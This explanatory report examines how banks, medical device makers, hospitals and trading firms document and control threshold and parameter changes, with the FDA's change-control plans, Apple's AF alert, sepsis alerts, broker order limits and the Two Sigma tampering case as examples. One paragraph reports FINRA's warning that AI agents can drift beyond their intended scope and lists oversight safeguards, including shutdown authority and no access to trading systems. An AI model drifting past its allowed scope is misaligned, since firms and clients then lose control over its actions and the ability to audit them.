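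According to the Justice Department's statement, management should test alert thresholds and document why they suit the bank's risks. New York has a similar requirement in Part 504 of its financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017. Covered banks must document their detection scenarios and the underlying assumptions, parameters and thresholds, and keep reviewing whether these remain relevant. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance. The rule covers banks with a state charter or licence, so it would not have applied to U.S. Bank, which has a national charter.

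A duty of this kind would have exposed the Query caps, because the committee had recorded no rationale for them. It would have been less effective against the decision to stop testing, for which the committee had recorded a rationale in its minutes. Prosecutors could contradict that rationale because the bank had also kept its test results and employees' messages about them.

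## Medical devices: threshold changes approved in advance

US law lets a medical device manufacturer get agreement to changes before making them. The manufacturer gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists the changes it expects to make to a product, how it will test each one and what result will count as a pass. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Many devices detect disease by comparing a score with a threshold, and a plan can cover a change to that threshold. The manufacturer documents such a change in advance, whereas U.S. Bank's committee wrote down a reason for ending its below-threshold tests after it had already decided to end them.

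### The statute

A manufacturer of a high-risk device generally needs premarket approval, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer files a 510(k) notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use a third route, De Novo. After any of these, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission. *PCCPs* (2026), a guide by Innolitics, a consultancy that works with device makers, puts the FDA's review of a 510(k) at 60 to 120 days. A company that retrained its model every quarter and filed a new 510(k) each time could spend most of the year waiting.

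Congress created an exception in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

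Section 515C also limits drift from one product to the next. A company that uses another company's device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Without that rule, each new product could miss slightly more cases than the one before it and still count as equivalent. The section applies to every type of device, with or without AI, as the FDA pointed out in a webinar.

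### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's advice for devices that contain AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued as final guidance that December. The FDA (2025) lists an August 2025 edition, with the same three parts, as current. That edition also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it marks a recommendation, but a manufacturer is bound by any plan the FDA has authorised for it.

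According to the December 2024 text, the first part, the description of modifications, should list each planned change separately, with its reason and expected performance. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to make updates, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every device will get the same one. For automatic updates, the agency suggests limiting what the software may change. An entry such as "we may adjust the threshold" would be too vague, but "we may move the threshold between 0.04 and 0.07 after retraining, at all sites at once and at most twice a year, to keep the miss rate below 20%" would probably be acceptable.

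The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will carry out and check each change. It covers data management, model retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The model's developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from sites that supplied none of the training data. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will ensure that a gain in sensitivity (the share of true cases the device catches) doesn't unacceptably reduce specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly classifies as negative).

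The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan allows a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity, and the manufacturer issues five updates. If it compared each update only with the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% and every update would pass. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep sensitivity from falling below 88%.

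If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a file was corrupt, for example, but a manufacturer could also use this exception to keep testing until a version passes. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse.

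In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with and without each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are each harmless can cause harm together, as the arithmetic for Apple's watch shows.

A traceability table links the planned changes to the protocol. Each row is a planned change, each column is one of the protocol's four components, and each cell lists a method and where to find it. In the FDA's sample table, all three changes share one update procedure, but each has its own performance test. An auditor who finds that a threshold has changed can use the row for that change to see which test the new value had to pass. The FDA cites the plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter, so the auditor can also tell which version applied.

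### Changes that still need a submission

If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the protocol, it documents the change and goes ahead. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. If the plan doesn't list the change, the manufacturer has to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as it would without a plan.

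One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original. If a new version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for determining the correct answer).

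Changing the plan generally also requires a submission. If a company departs from its plan, its device usually becomes "adulterated and misbranded", the legal terms for a product the company may not sell, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

Small edits can escape FDA review. A change that wouldn't have needed a submission doesn't count as a departure from the plan, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change needs one. A 2019 FDA discussion paper includes changes that significantly affect a device's clinical functionality or performance specifications among those that may need a submission. An edit that doubled the number of missed cases would surely qualify, but one that raised it by 3% might not, and then the only record of the decision would be in the company's own files.

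### Apple's irregular-rhythm alert

Apple has a plan that explicitly covers a threshold. The Apple Watch measures the wearer's pulse while they are still and checks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. One algorithm classifies each recording of the intervals between beats, called a tachogram, and a second sends a notification if enough tachograms are irregular within a certain period.

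The FDA cleared the plan on 21 July 2023. Innolitics' *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm* reproduces the agency's letter and Apple's summary. The device was identical to a version the FDA had already cleared, IRNF 2.0, and Apple made the submission only to add the plan. It allows two groups of changes:

| What Apple may change | What must stay the same | What Apple must show |
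|---|---|---|
| The threshold for classifying a tachogram as atrial fibrillation; the training data | Sensor signal, type of output, intended use, the confirmation algorithm | Sensitivity and specificity substantially equivalent to IRNF 2.0 |
| How many tachograms must be irregular, and over what period, before a notification | Inputs, type of output, intended use, the tachogram classifier | Positive predictive value substantially equivalent to IRNF 2.0 |

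Positive predictive value is the share of notifications that are correct. Apple uses "operating point" to mean the classification threshold, not the resulting error rates.

Apple's published table gives no upper or lower limit for the threshold and doesn't specify how close the error rates must be to count as equivalent. According to the summary, the plan defines a region of permitted changes and specifies the sample sizes, analysis methods and acceptance criteria, but the table omits the numbers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Apple stays within the range the FDA authorised. Josh Oyster, a lawyer quoted in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, complained more broadly that it is hard to find out which devices have plans and exactly what the plans cover.

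The missing margin is itself a tolerance parameter, and in this case it matters more than the threshold. Apple reports a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 99.3% from a clinical study in which, according to Innolitics, participants also wore an electrocardiogram patch as the reference. If "equivalent" allowed sensitivity to drop by two percentage points, Apple could miss 20 more of every 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation. With a margin of five points, it could miss 50 more.

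Even so, Apple must match on both measures, so with an unchanged classifier it can move the threshold only as far as the tighter of the two margins allows. It has more room after retraining, when it can move the threshold to restore the earlier error rates, as Shire and Kim did with their safety filters. The plan therefore lets Apple change the threshold's value fairly freely but gives it much less freedom to change the balance of errors.

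The rule that one algorithm stays fixed while Apple changes the other also makes sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy wearer has a 10% chance of an irregular result on each tachogram, and that the watch needs five irregular results in a row. If the results were independent, the chance of a false notification from any five readings would be

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Suppose a lower threshold doubles the chance of an irregular result to 20%. The chance of a false notification becomes 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,100, which is 32 times higher. Requiring four irregular results instead of five would raise that chance another fivefold, to 1 in 625. Readings from one person are not independent, so the true effect would differ, but a modest change to one setting can have a large effect because of the other.

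The result of the test for the second group of changes depends on the share of participants who have atrial fibrillation. With Apple's reported sensitivity and specificity, 56% of notifications would be correct if 1% of participants had the condition, and 87% if 5% did. Apple therefore needs to use comparable groups, or a worse setting could pass because more of the new participants had the condition. The plan sets minimum demographic requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone, based on the US population. These help because atrial fibrillation is much more common in older people, but they don't set the share of participants who have it.

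Apple trains, tunes and locks each new version before release, so a watch doesn't adjust its own threshold while being worn. Apple tells users about a change through updated instructions for use, but it is unclear whether many wearers read them. A wearer who doesn't read them gets no signal that the watch has become slightly less sensitive.

### Plans with public numbers

Other manufacturers have published more. Natural Cycles makes an app that estimates fertility from body temperature and shows a green day when the risk of pregnancy is low and a red day when it is not. Its 2024 plan covers adding new wearable thermometers. Innolitics reports that a new thermometer must score at least 96.5% on a measure of how well the app avoids wrongly showing green in the fertile window. It must also add no more than two red days per cycle compared with an oral thermometer. The company has therefore set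 public limits on both wrong green days, which can lead to an unwanted pregnancy, and unnecessary red days, which are a nuisance.

The 96.5% minimum applies to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a small study is less likely to pass. If the true score were 98% and the interval had the usual 95% coverage, the company would need roughly 330 independent observations for the lower end to reach 96.5%. If the criterion applied only to the average, a company could pass by chance with 30 observations.

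The genetic testing company 23andMe also has a plan with numerical limits. It may add variants of two cancer-related genes to a report if, among other conditions, its results agree with a reference method at least 99% of the time. Neither plan concerns a threshold, but a company could publish limits on threshold changes in the same form.

The FDA has guidance on plans for changing the cutoff in antibiotic susceptibility tests. Laboratories use these tests to predict whether a drug will work on a patient's infection. They compare a measurement with a breakpoint, the value that separates susceptible bacteria from resistant ones. Breakpoints change as resistance develops, and the guidance explains how a manufacturer can use a 510(k) to set up a plan for updating them. The FDA (2024) cited this guidance in a draft on plans for all types of device. Test manufacturers take new breakpoints from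 those the FDA recognises and publishes, whereas Apple proposes its own threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the result passes.

### The records behind a plan

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer keeps records of the changes it makes. The FDA asks for a summary of these changes only if the company later makes another submission, and even then does not intend to review their adequacy again. Otherwise, the FDA would have to find a bad change through an inspection, a complaint or a report of harm. The plan's value as an audit trail therefore depends on two sets of rules about company records.

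The device quality-system rule, 21 CFR Part 820, has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. Before a manufacturer puts a design change into effect, it must determine how significant the change is for the device's performance and safety, then review, verify and approve the change, and validate it where appropriate. It must keep records of the change and the review for at least the lifetime of the device, and for no less than two years after release. Any alteration to a record must remain identifiable.

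The older version of Part 820 was more specific than ISO 13485 in two ways that matter for thresholds. It required the record of a document change to include a description, the documents affected, the approver's signature, the date of approval and the date the change took effect. It also required design reviews to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires approval and calls for specialists at reviews, but it doesn't list those contents for the record or explicitly require an independent reviewer. Existing companies can keep their old forms and probably will, but a new company could comply with a less detailed record.

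The other set of rules is 21 CFR Part 11, which governs electronic records that FDA regulations require. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value, so if an engineer edits a threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 in such a record, the 0.60 must stay readable. The company must keep the audit trail for as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

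Part 11 also requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. This distinguishes the engineer who typed 0.55 from the person who approved it. With such a field, the colleague at U.S. Bank who acknowledged the SearchSpace validation would at least have had to record what his acknowledgment meant.

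The audit-trail clause in Part 11 doesn't require a reason for the change, whereas the FDA's rules for laboratory safety studies in 21 CFR Part 58 require anyone who changes an automated data entry to give one. A PCCP partly fills the gap, because it contains a rationale for each type of change. But that rationale may be three years old when someone uses it, and it can't explain why the company chose 0.55 in March instead of 0.58 in June. The clause is also weaker in practice, because the FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing it, although companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in other regulations.

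The guidance on plans goes further on reconstructing past decisions. The FDA asks how users will see which version produced a given result, and notes that many devices need a new identifier for each new version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model, and whether it will tell people if the result would have been meaningfully different. Banks have no comparable prompt to go back to applicants they refused under an old cutoff. However, these are only questions for the manufacturer to consider, and it can decide not to rerun the data or tell anyone about a different result.

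### Sepsis alerts: when the hospital sets the threshold

Hospitals that buy sepsis software often choose the alert threshold themselves. The best-known evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), is now dated. It applied the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model to 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

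Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, but a hospital still needs to set a threshold for it. If staff find the alerts tiresome, the hospital can raise the threshold or turn the alerts off, as the University of Michigan did in 2020. For an audit trail, turning them off amounts to an extreme threshold change, because it has the same effect as setting the threshold so high that no patient triggers an alert.

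A manufacturer that made the same edit would have to follow all the rules described so far, but a hospital usually doesn't have to follow any of them. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans is addressed to manufacturers. Part 11 applies to records that FDA regulations require, and those regulations don't generally require a hospital to record how it configures an alert. Congress also excluded some software functions from the definition of a device, so device rules don't cover them. Where none of these rules apply, the hospital's own committees and its software supplier decide who approves the new threshold and whether anyone records the reason.

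A plan can cover local changes if the manufacturer makes them. The FDA asks for a description of the local conditions that would justify such a change, and wants the labelling to cover site-specific modifications. Innolitics reports that the agency has already cleared a plan for tuning at individual sites. Two hospitals could therefore end up with the same threshold for the same reason, but with a test protocol and signed approval on record at one and only an entry in a settings menu at the other.

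### Whether a plan can cover an untested site

Differences between sites are a serious problem for any plan that approves a range of thresholds. Michigan's threshold for version 2 of the Epic model was 14, but Emory needed 37, which no one could have predicted from Michigan's threshold. A plan that permitted thresholds between 10 and 20 would have been useless at Emory.

This problem is less serious when the plan approves a test for choosing the threshold. A manufacturer could commit to setting the threshold at each site so that the model catches at least 60% of sepsis cases in the past year's records and produces no more than a stated number of alerts per 100 patients. That rule would have led to different thresholds at Michigan and Emory without anyone predicting them. If no threshold at a new hospital met both limits, the manufacturer couldn't go ahead there under the plan. The FDA's ventilator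 example works in much the same way. The company retrains and validates the software on new data, then releases it only at the sites where the change applies.

A local test uses past patients, though, and next year's patients may be different. The FDA relies on monitoring to address this. It expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make changes, and it asks whether they have a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" It also asks how they will detect a decline in particular groups of patients, how they will respond to unexpected problems, and whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. But it sets no minimum frequency for monitoring and no level of decline that would trigger action.

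How soon monitoring would catch a problem depends on what the manufacturer or hospital counts. A rise in alerts is easy to detect. In a hospital with 300 patients, an alert rate of 9% means alerts for about 27 patients a day, and chance would rarely push that above 37. When the rate rose to 21% in the first weeks of COVID-19, such a hospital would have had alerts for 63 patients a day. Anybody watching the count would have noticed the increase within a day, but they couldn't have told from the count whether the extra alerts were false.

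An increase in missed cases takes much longer to detect. Suppose a model catches 62% of sepsis cases when a hospital switches it on, but later only 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, the hospital needs about 190 patients with sepsis. If 3.3% of patients develop it, that is about 5,700 hospital stays, or nearly six months for a hospital that admits 1,000 people a month. In that time the model would miss about 19 patients it would have caught before. Pooling data from many hospitals would be quicker but hide a decline that affected only one of them.

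Missed cases are even harder for Apple to measure. Someone who receives a notification may see a doctor, and the result could in principle reach the company. But someone with atrial fibrillation who receives no notification usually has no reason to get tested, so ordinary monitoring can't measure the misses. Apple would have to run another study with reference electrocardiograms.

Returning to an earlier version also works only if the update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old threshold will do no better than the new one and may do worse. The manufacturer then needs to make another change. If the plan doesn't cover that change, the manufacturer must file a new submission, and patients continue to use a device known to be off target in the meantime.

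## Trading firms: order limits and the Two Sigma parameter changes

A trading desk sometimes has to raise a limit within minutes because a customer's large order is waiting, and wants to restore the old limit by the afternoon, whereas a device manufacturer may wait months for permission to change a threshold. US regulators let brokers set and change their own limits, but expect them to keep control of those limits and be able to justify them.

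### What a pre-trade limit does

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, or that let customers do so through them. These brokers must have automatic controls that stop a bad order before it reaches the market. A credit or capital limit caps the total exposure a customer or the broker can build up. A price or size limit catches mistakes, such as an offer to sell shares at a hundredth of their market value. The broker must also block orders that look like accidental duplicates.

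A size limit on each order isn't enough by itself. Suppose a broker allows at most 10,000 shares per order, and faulty software sends 50 orders a second for 9,000 shares each. Every order passes the check, and after one minute the software has ordered 27 million shares. A limit on the total shares ordered over a few seconds would stop the software almost at once, while a credit limit would stop it only after the exposure had grown too large.

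When a limit blocks a genuine order (a false positive), the customer complains immediately. A mistaken order that gets through (a false negative) is rare but can ruin the firm. A manager who hears about false positives every week and sees a serious false negative once in ten years will be tempted to loosen the limits.

Merrill Lynch set its order limits so high that they had almost no effect. In September 2016 the SEC announced a $12.5 million penalty against the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Merrill's erroneous orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm's limit was 5 million shares per order, about 63 days' volume. A trader who meant to sell 40,000 shares and typed two extra zeros would have passed the check. An auditor would have had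 to compare the limit with the stock's daily volume to see that it was useless.

The market access rule also requires a broker to keep its limits under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from someone else, but it can't let customers set their own limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, much as a senior officer of a New York bank does for money-laundering thresholds.

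Examiners were still finding faults of this kind nine years after the Merrill case, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Some firms had limits that were unreasonable for their business, and some had no documents to show why their limits were reasonable. Some had let an exchange or trading system set financial thresholds for their orders without their involvement. These firms could not have explained a change to a threshold, because someone at another company had made it.

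Other firms had excluded whole types of order from their price checks. FINRA gives the example of limit-on-close orders, which trade at the closing price if it is no worse than the price set in the order. Such an exclusion loosens the firm's controls without changing any limit, so a log of edits to the limits would not show it.

### Temporary increases and their reversal

FINRA also criticised how firms changed credit and capital limits during the trading day. Some didn't require approval before an increase or didn't record a justification, and some had no way to ensure that temporary increases ended. As good practice, FINRA recommends a process for requesting, approving, reviewing and documenting each increase, and for returning the limit to its original value. It also suggests that firms check any software that reverses increases automatically, and train traders to request increases properly.

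Suppose a broker raises a customer's limit from $50 million to $200 million at 10:05 to handle a one-off trade. A good log entry records the trader who asked, the risk officer who agreed, the reason, and an expiry time of 16:30. If the entry has no expiry time and nobody remembers to lower the limit, it could still be $200 million months later. If the customer's software then malfunctions, the broker's exposure could be four times what it normally accepts. An investigator would find a properly approved change, even though the risk officer meant it to last only that day.

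An expiry time would be useful outside trading as well. A hospital that raised its sepsis threshold during a surge of patients could set the old value to return after four weeks unless somebody renewed the change. Anyone who wanted to keep the higher threshold would have to give a new reason, whereas in most systems a temporary setting stays in place if everyone forgets about it.

FINRA also recommends that firms keep evidence of why they still use each control and parameter, and the information behind decisions to "adjust, maintain or create" controls. This includes limits they leave unchanged, because a fixed limit can loosen as the market changes. A limit of 50,000 shares is a tenth of daily trading in a stock that trades 500,000 shares a day. If trading falls to 100,000 shares a day, the same limit allows an order for half the day's volume. A yearly review should catch this, but FINRA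 found firms that could not show which systems, controls or thresholds they had reviewed.

The market access rule behind these recommendations is enforceable, although the recommendations are not rules. A broker with undocumented limits is therefore in a weaker position than a bank that ignores the 2026 guidance on models.

Under a separate SEC rule, brokers and exchanges report every order, modification, cancellation and trade in US shares and listed options to a consolidated audit trail. FINRA allows the clocks that time those events to drift by up to 50 milliseconds. This market-wide decision log does not show what limit a broker applied to an order or who had recently raised that limit, so an investigator depends on the broker's own records for those facts.

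### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

A hard block rejects an order outright. A soft block holds it until a person decides whether to release it, and releasing it is an override. If traders can release their own orders without giving a reason, a soft block does little to constrain them.

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading unit meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but an input error created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions through the day, and the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described these events when they fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in May 2024.

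The trader had received a pop-up containing 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without reading the rest. Citigroup had no hard block to reject the whole basket. A warning system can therefore fail by producing too many warnings as well as too few, as the University of Michigan's nurses found with their sepsis alerts.

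For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written procedures, a recorded reason for each release and a separate supervisor's review of the reasons. Requiring a reason might have helped at Citigroup, since a trader who had to explain a $444 billion share sale would probably have looked at the figure again. The supervisor's review would have come too late unless it took place before the release. A hard block is the better control for an error this large, because no trader at any bank has a good reason to sell that much in a day.

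FINRA has also found undocumented overrides in bond pricing. Some firms let their representatives replace the market price calculated by software, and kept no record of why the change was needed or how the representatives arrived at the new price. As with the underwriters at Earnest, an investigator could learn little from the software's output about what a customer actually paid.

AI agents raise the question of whether software should be able to change these settings at all. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the next edition of the oversight report, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope, and that "limited auditability" may make the risks worse. Its suggested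 safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. An agent without that access can't raise a limit or release a blocked order. For years, nothing comparable stopped many employees at the investment manager Two Sigma from changing the settings of its live trading models.

### Approved code and editable parameters

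Two Sigma invests clients' money using computer models that forecast prices. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers over their control of those models. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. They are investment advisers, so the SEC relied on an adviser's general duties to have written procedures and supervise its staff, not on the market access rule for brokers. Order limits would have been little help anyway, because they check the size and price of an order but not whether the model behind it is using the settings the firm approved.

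Two Sigma kept its models' code in a controlled file, but many employees could edit celFS, the database that held some of the models' parameters (the numbers the code reads when it runs). Before a model could trade, it had to go through one of two approval routes, PAM or the lighter Mini-PAM. Reviewers could assess a model only with the parameters it had at the time, so someone who later edited celFS could change the model's behavior without changing its code.

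Suppose a model multiplies each of two signals by a weight and adds the results. Reviewers approve it with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a month later somebody swaps them. The running code is still identical to the approved code, so a check on the file would find nothing wrong. Yet the model now relies mainly on a signal that the reviewers expected it to almost ignore. An operator has the same weakness if it keeps a classifier under strict version control but stores the cutoff in a loosely guarded settings file.

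Two Sigma's employees had identified the problem by March 2019. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) summarises the SEC's finding that staff warned of "unfettered access" to the parameter database and that the firm took four years to address the vulnerabilities. In May 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote data in celFS. This was the kind of change staff had warned about, and it should have settled any argument about whether the risk was real.

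Two Sigma responded in June 2022 with a ticket system for parameter changes. The system logged each request that a modeller submitted, but nobody was assigned to review the requests, so the firm had no way to refuse a change.

### What a decorrelation parameter does

The SEC found that one modeller changed the decorrelation parameters of 14 models that were trading with clients' money. The modeller edited celFS directly at first and later used tickets. Two Sigma's monitoring did not uncover the changes until August 2023.

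An investment firm that already has a good forecasting model gains little from a copy of it. What it wants from a new model is information that the others lack. Decorrelation removes the part of a new model's forecast that overlaps with existing forecasts. In a simple, invented version, let g be the existing model's forecast and f the new one's, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, the decorrelated forecast is

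h = f − λ × ρ × g

The parameter λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. At λ = 1 the result has no correlation with the existing model, and at λ = 0 the new forecast is unchanged.

Suppose the new forecast is mostly a copy, f = 0.8g + 0.6u, where u is the new part. Suppose also that accuracy, measured as the correlation between a forecast and later returns, is 0.05 for g and 0.01 for u. Small correlations can be valuable to a firm that makes many trades. The table gives the result for three values of λ.

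| λ | Correlation with the existing model | Accuracy of the new model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.046 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0 makes the new model look more than four times as accurate, but all the improvement comes from the existing model. The best forecast the firm could build from both models has an accuracy of 0.051 in every row, compared with 0.050 for the existing model alone. A modeller whose pay depends on how accurate the new model looks has a reason to lower λ, even though the firm has no reason to pay for the apparent improvement.

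The change also increases risk. If the firm gives the two models equal weight, assuming they are independent, it expects the combined forecast to vary √2, or 1.41, times as much as either one alone. With a correlation of 0.8, it varies √3.6, or 1.90, times as much. The firm's bets are then about a third larger than it intended, and concentrated in the existing model's trades. A decorrelation parameter is therefore a tolerance parameter, because it sets how much duplication the firm will accept and so how much it can lose when one forecast is wrong.

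Duplication is fairly easy to detect from the outputs alone. If two unrelated models each forecast 1,000 stocks, and the stocks were independent, chance would seldom push the correlation between the forecasts above 0.06 on a given day. Real stocks move together, so the threshold would have to be higher, but a correlation of 0.55 or 0.80 should still stand out within days. Employees noticed unexpectedly high correlations in 2023, according to the authorities' account in Stempel's Reuters story on the later charges against the modeller. The SEC says the changes had begun in 2021. Either nobody was regularly making this comparison for these models, or the changes had a smaller effect at first than the ones in the example.

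### Gains, losses and the penalty

The altered models made more than $400 million for some of Two Sigma's funds and accounts and lost about $165 million for others. The clients who lost money had not agreed to subsidise the funds that gained, and Two Sigma later repaid the losses. The net gain across clients and funds was at least $235 million, so anyone who monitored only total profit would have thought the models were doing well.

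To calculate how much a change cost, a firm has to work out what would have happened without it. For Two Sigma, that presumably meant rerunning 14 models with their approved parameters over nearly two years and comparing the resulting trades with the actual ones. A firm can do this only if it still has the approved values and the data the models received each day. If a database edit overwrites the old value and no copy exists elsewhere, the firm can't calculate what it owes.

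The two companies agreed to pay $45 million each, or $90 million in total. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had broken a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, so the penalty covers more than the parameter failures. The two failings are related, because the firm had been slow to act on its employees' warnings, and an employee who gets no response inside a firm may want to complain outside it.

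### A recorded change and an authorised one

According to the SEC, the modeller made the changes between November 2021 and August 2023. The ticket system began in June 2022, so it was running for about 14 of those 21 months. Nobody read the log, so it is unsurprising that logging neither deterred the modeller nor alerted anyone else.

The tickets showed only that someone had asked for a change. An auditor who sampled the parameter changes and found a ticket for each might well have concluded that the control was working, because a ticket is easily mistaken for an approval. It has a number, a date, a named requester and usually a status such as "completed". Authorisation also requires someone with the authority to refuse, which is why organisations separate proposing changes from approving them.

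An auditor can test for this by looking for refusals. If reviewers received 500 requests in a year and refused none, either staff request only sensible changes or nobody is assessing the requests. The time between request and completion helps to distinguish the two, since nobody can assess a complicated change in four seconds. The auditor can also ask the reviewer what evidence they saw. For a decorrelation parameter, that would be the model's correlation with other models before and after the change.

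Trading desks also make changes that are authorised but not recorded. For example, a risk officer agrees to a higher credit limit over the phone, and nobody writes it down. If the customer later defaults, the firm can't distinguish that increase from one the trader made alone. FINRA's recommended process for temporary increases addresses both unauthorised and unrecorded changes, because it includes approval and documentation.

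There is a reasonable case against sending every parameter edit through full approval. Markets change, a modeller may need to correct a fault quickly, and reviewers who face hundreds of trivial requests will start approving them unread. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, because a small change to one parameter can matter more than a large change to another. Two Sigma could have run the model with the old and new values and required review when the forecasts differed by more than a set amount. Europe's rules for banks' capital models similarly classify a change partly by its effect on measured risk. A firm would also have to compare live settings with the last approved ones to catch a series of small edits that each stayed below the limit, as the FDA wants device makers to compare each update with the original.

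### The cases against Jian Wu

The firm's settlement did not establish any wrongdoing by the modeller. Jian Wu had already identified himself as that employee in a December 2023 court filing, and the authorities brought two cases against him on 11 September 2025. They have not proved the allegations in either case.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the civil complaint, in which the agency alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate other models' forecasts. As a result, according to the complaint, Two Sigma traded for clients in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies.

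According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the criminal indictment also alleges that, before approval, Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If that is true, the approval rested on bad evidence, and a log that began on the day of release would have recorded the wrong starting point as approved. The FDA's guidance on device plans addresses this risk by keeping test data away from the model's developers.

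Prosecutors also allege that Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm discovered the scheme. If a database stores only the latest value, someone could erase the evidence of tampering by restoring the original number. Under the rule for electronic records in 21 CFR Part 11, a change must not obscure the previous entry, so both the tampering and the attempt to reverse it would remain visible.

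According to Stempel, the authorities say Wu received $23.5 million in 2022. The SEC said Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of his performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years. The alleged harm to clients was at least $165 million, about seven times what he received in 2022.

In the 2023 filing, nearly two years before the charges, Wu asked the court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had spoken to investors and journalists about the matter, because he planned to sue for defamation. According to ThinkAdvisor, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without seeking approval.

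The SEC found that Two Sigma left its parameters open to many employees for years, which supports the first part of that defence. But weak controls don't make a change authorised, and they don't rebut the allegation that Wu misled the firm about what his models were doing. His claim about common practice could matter more. If colleagues routinely edited live parameters without approval, prosecutors may find it harder to show that he knew he was breaking a rule. The tickets could help either side. Wu's lawyers could ask why a man hiding his changes would file requests for them, and prosecutors could reply that he knew nobody would read them. If Two Sigma had assigned a reviewer and required a reason for each change, a court could now compare Wu's stated purpose for every edit with its effect.

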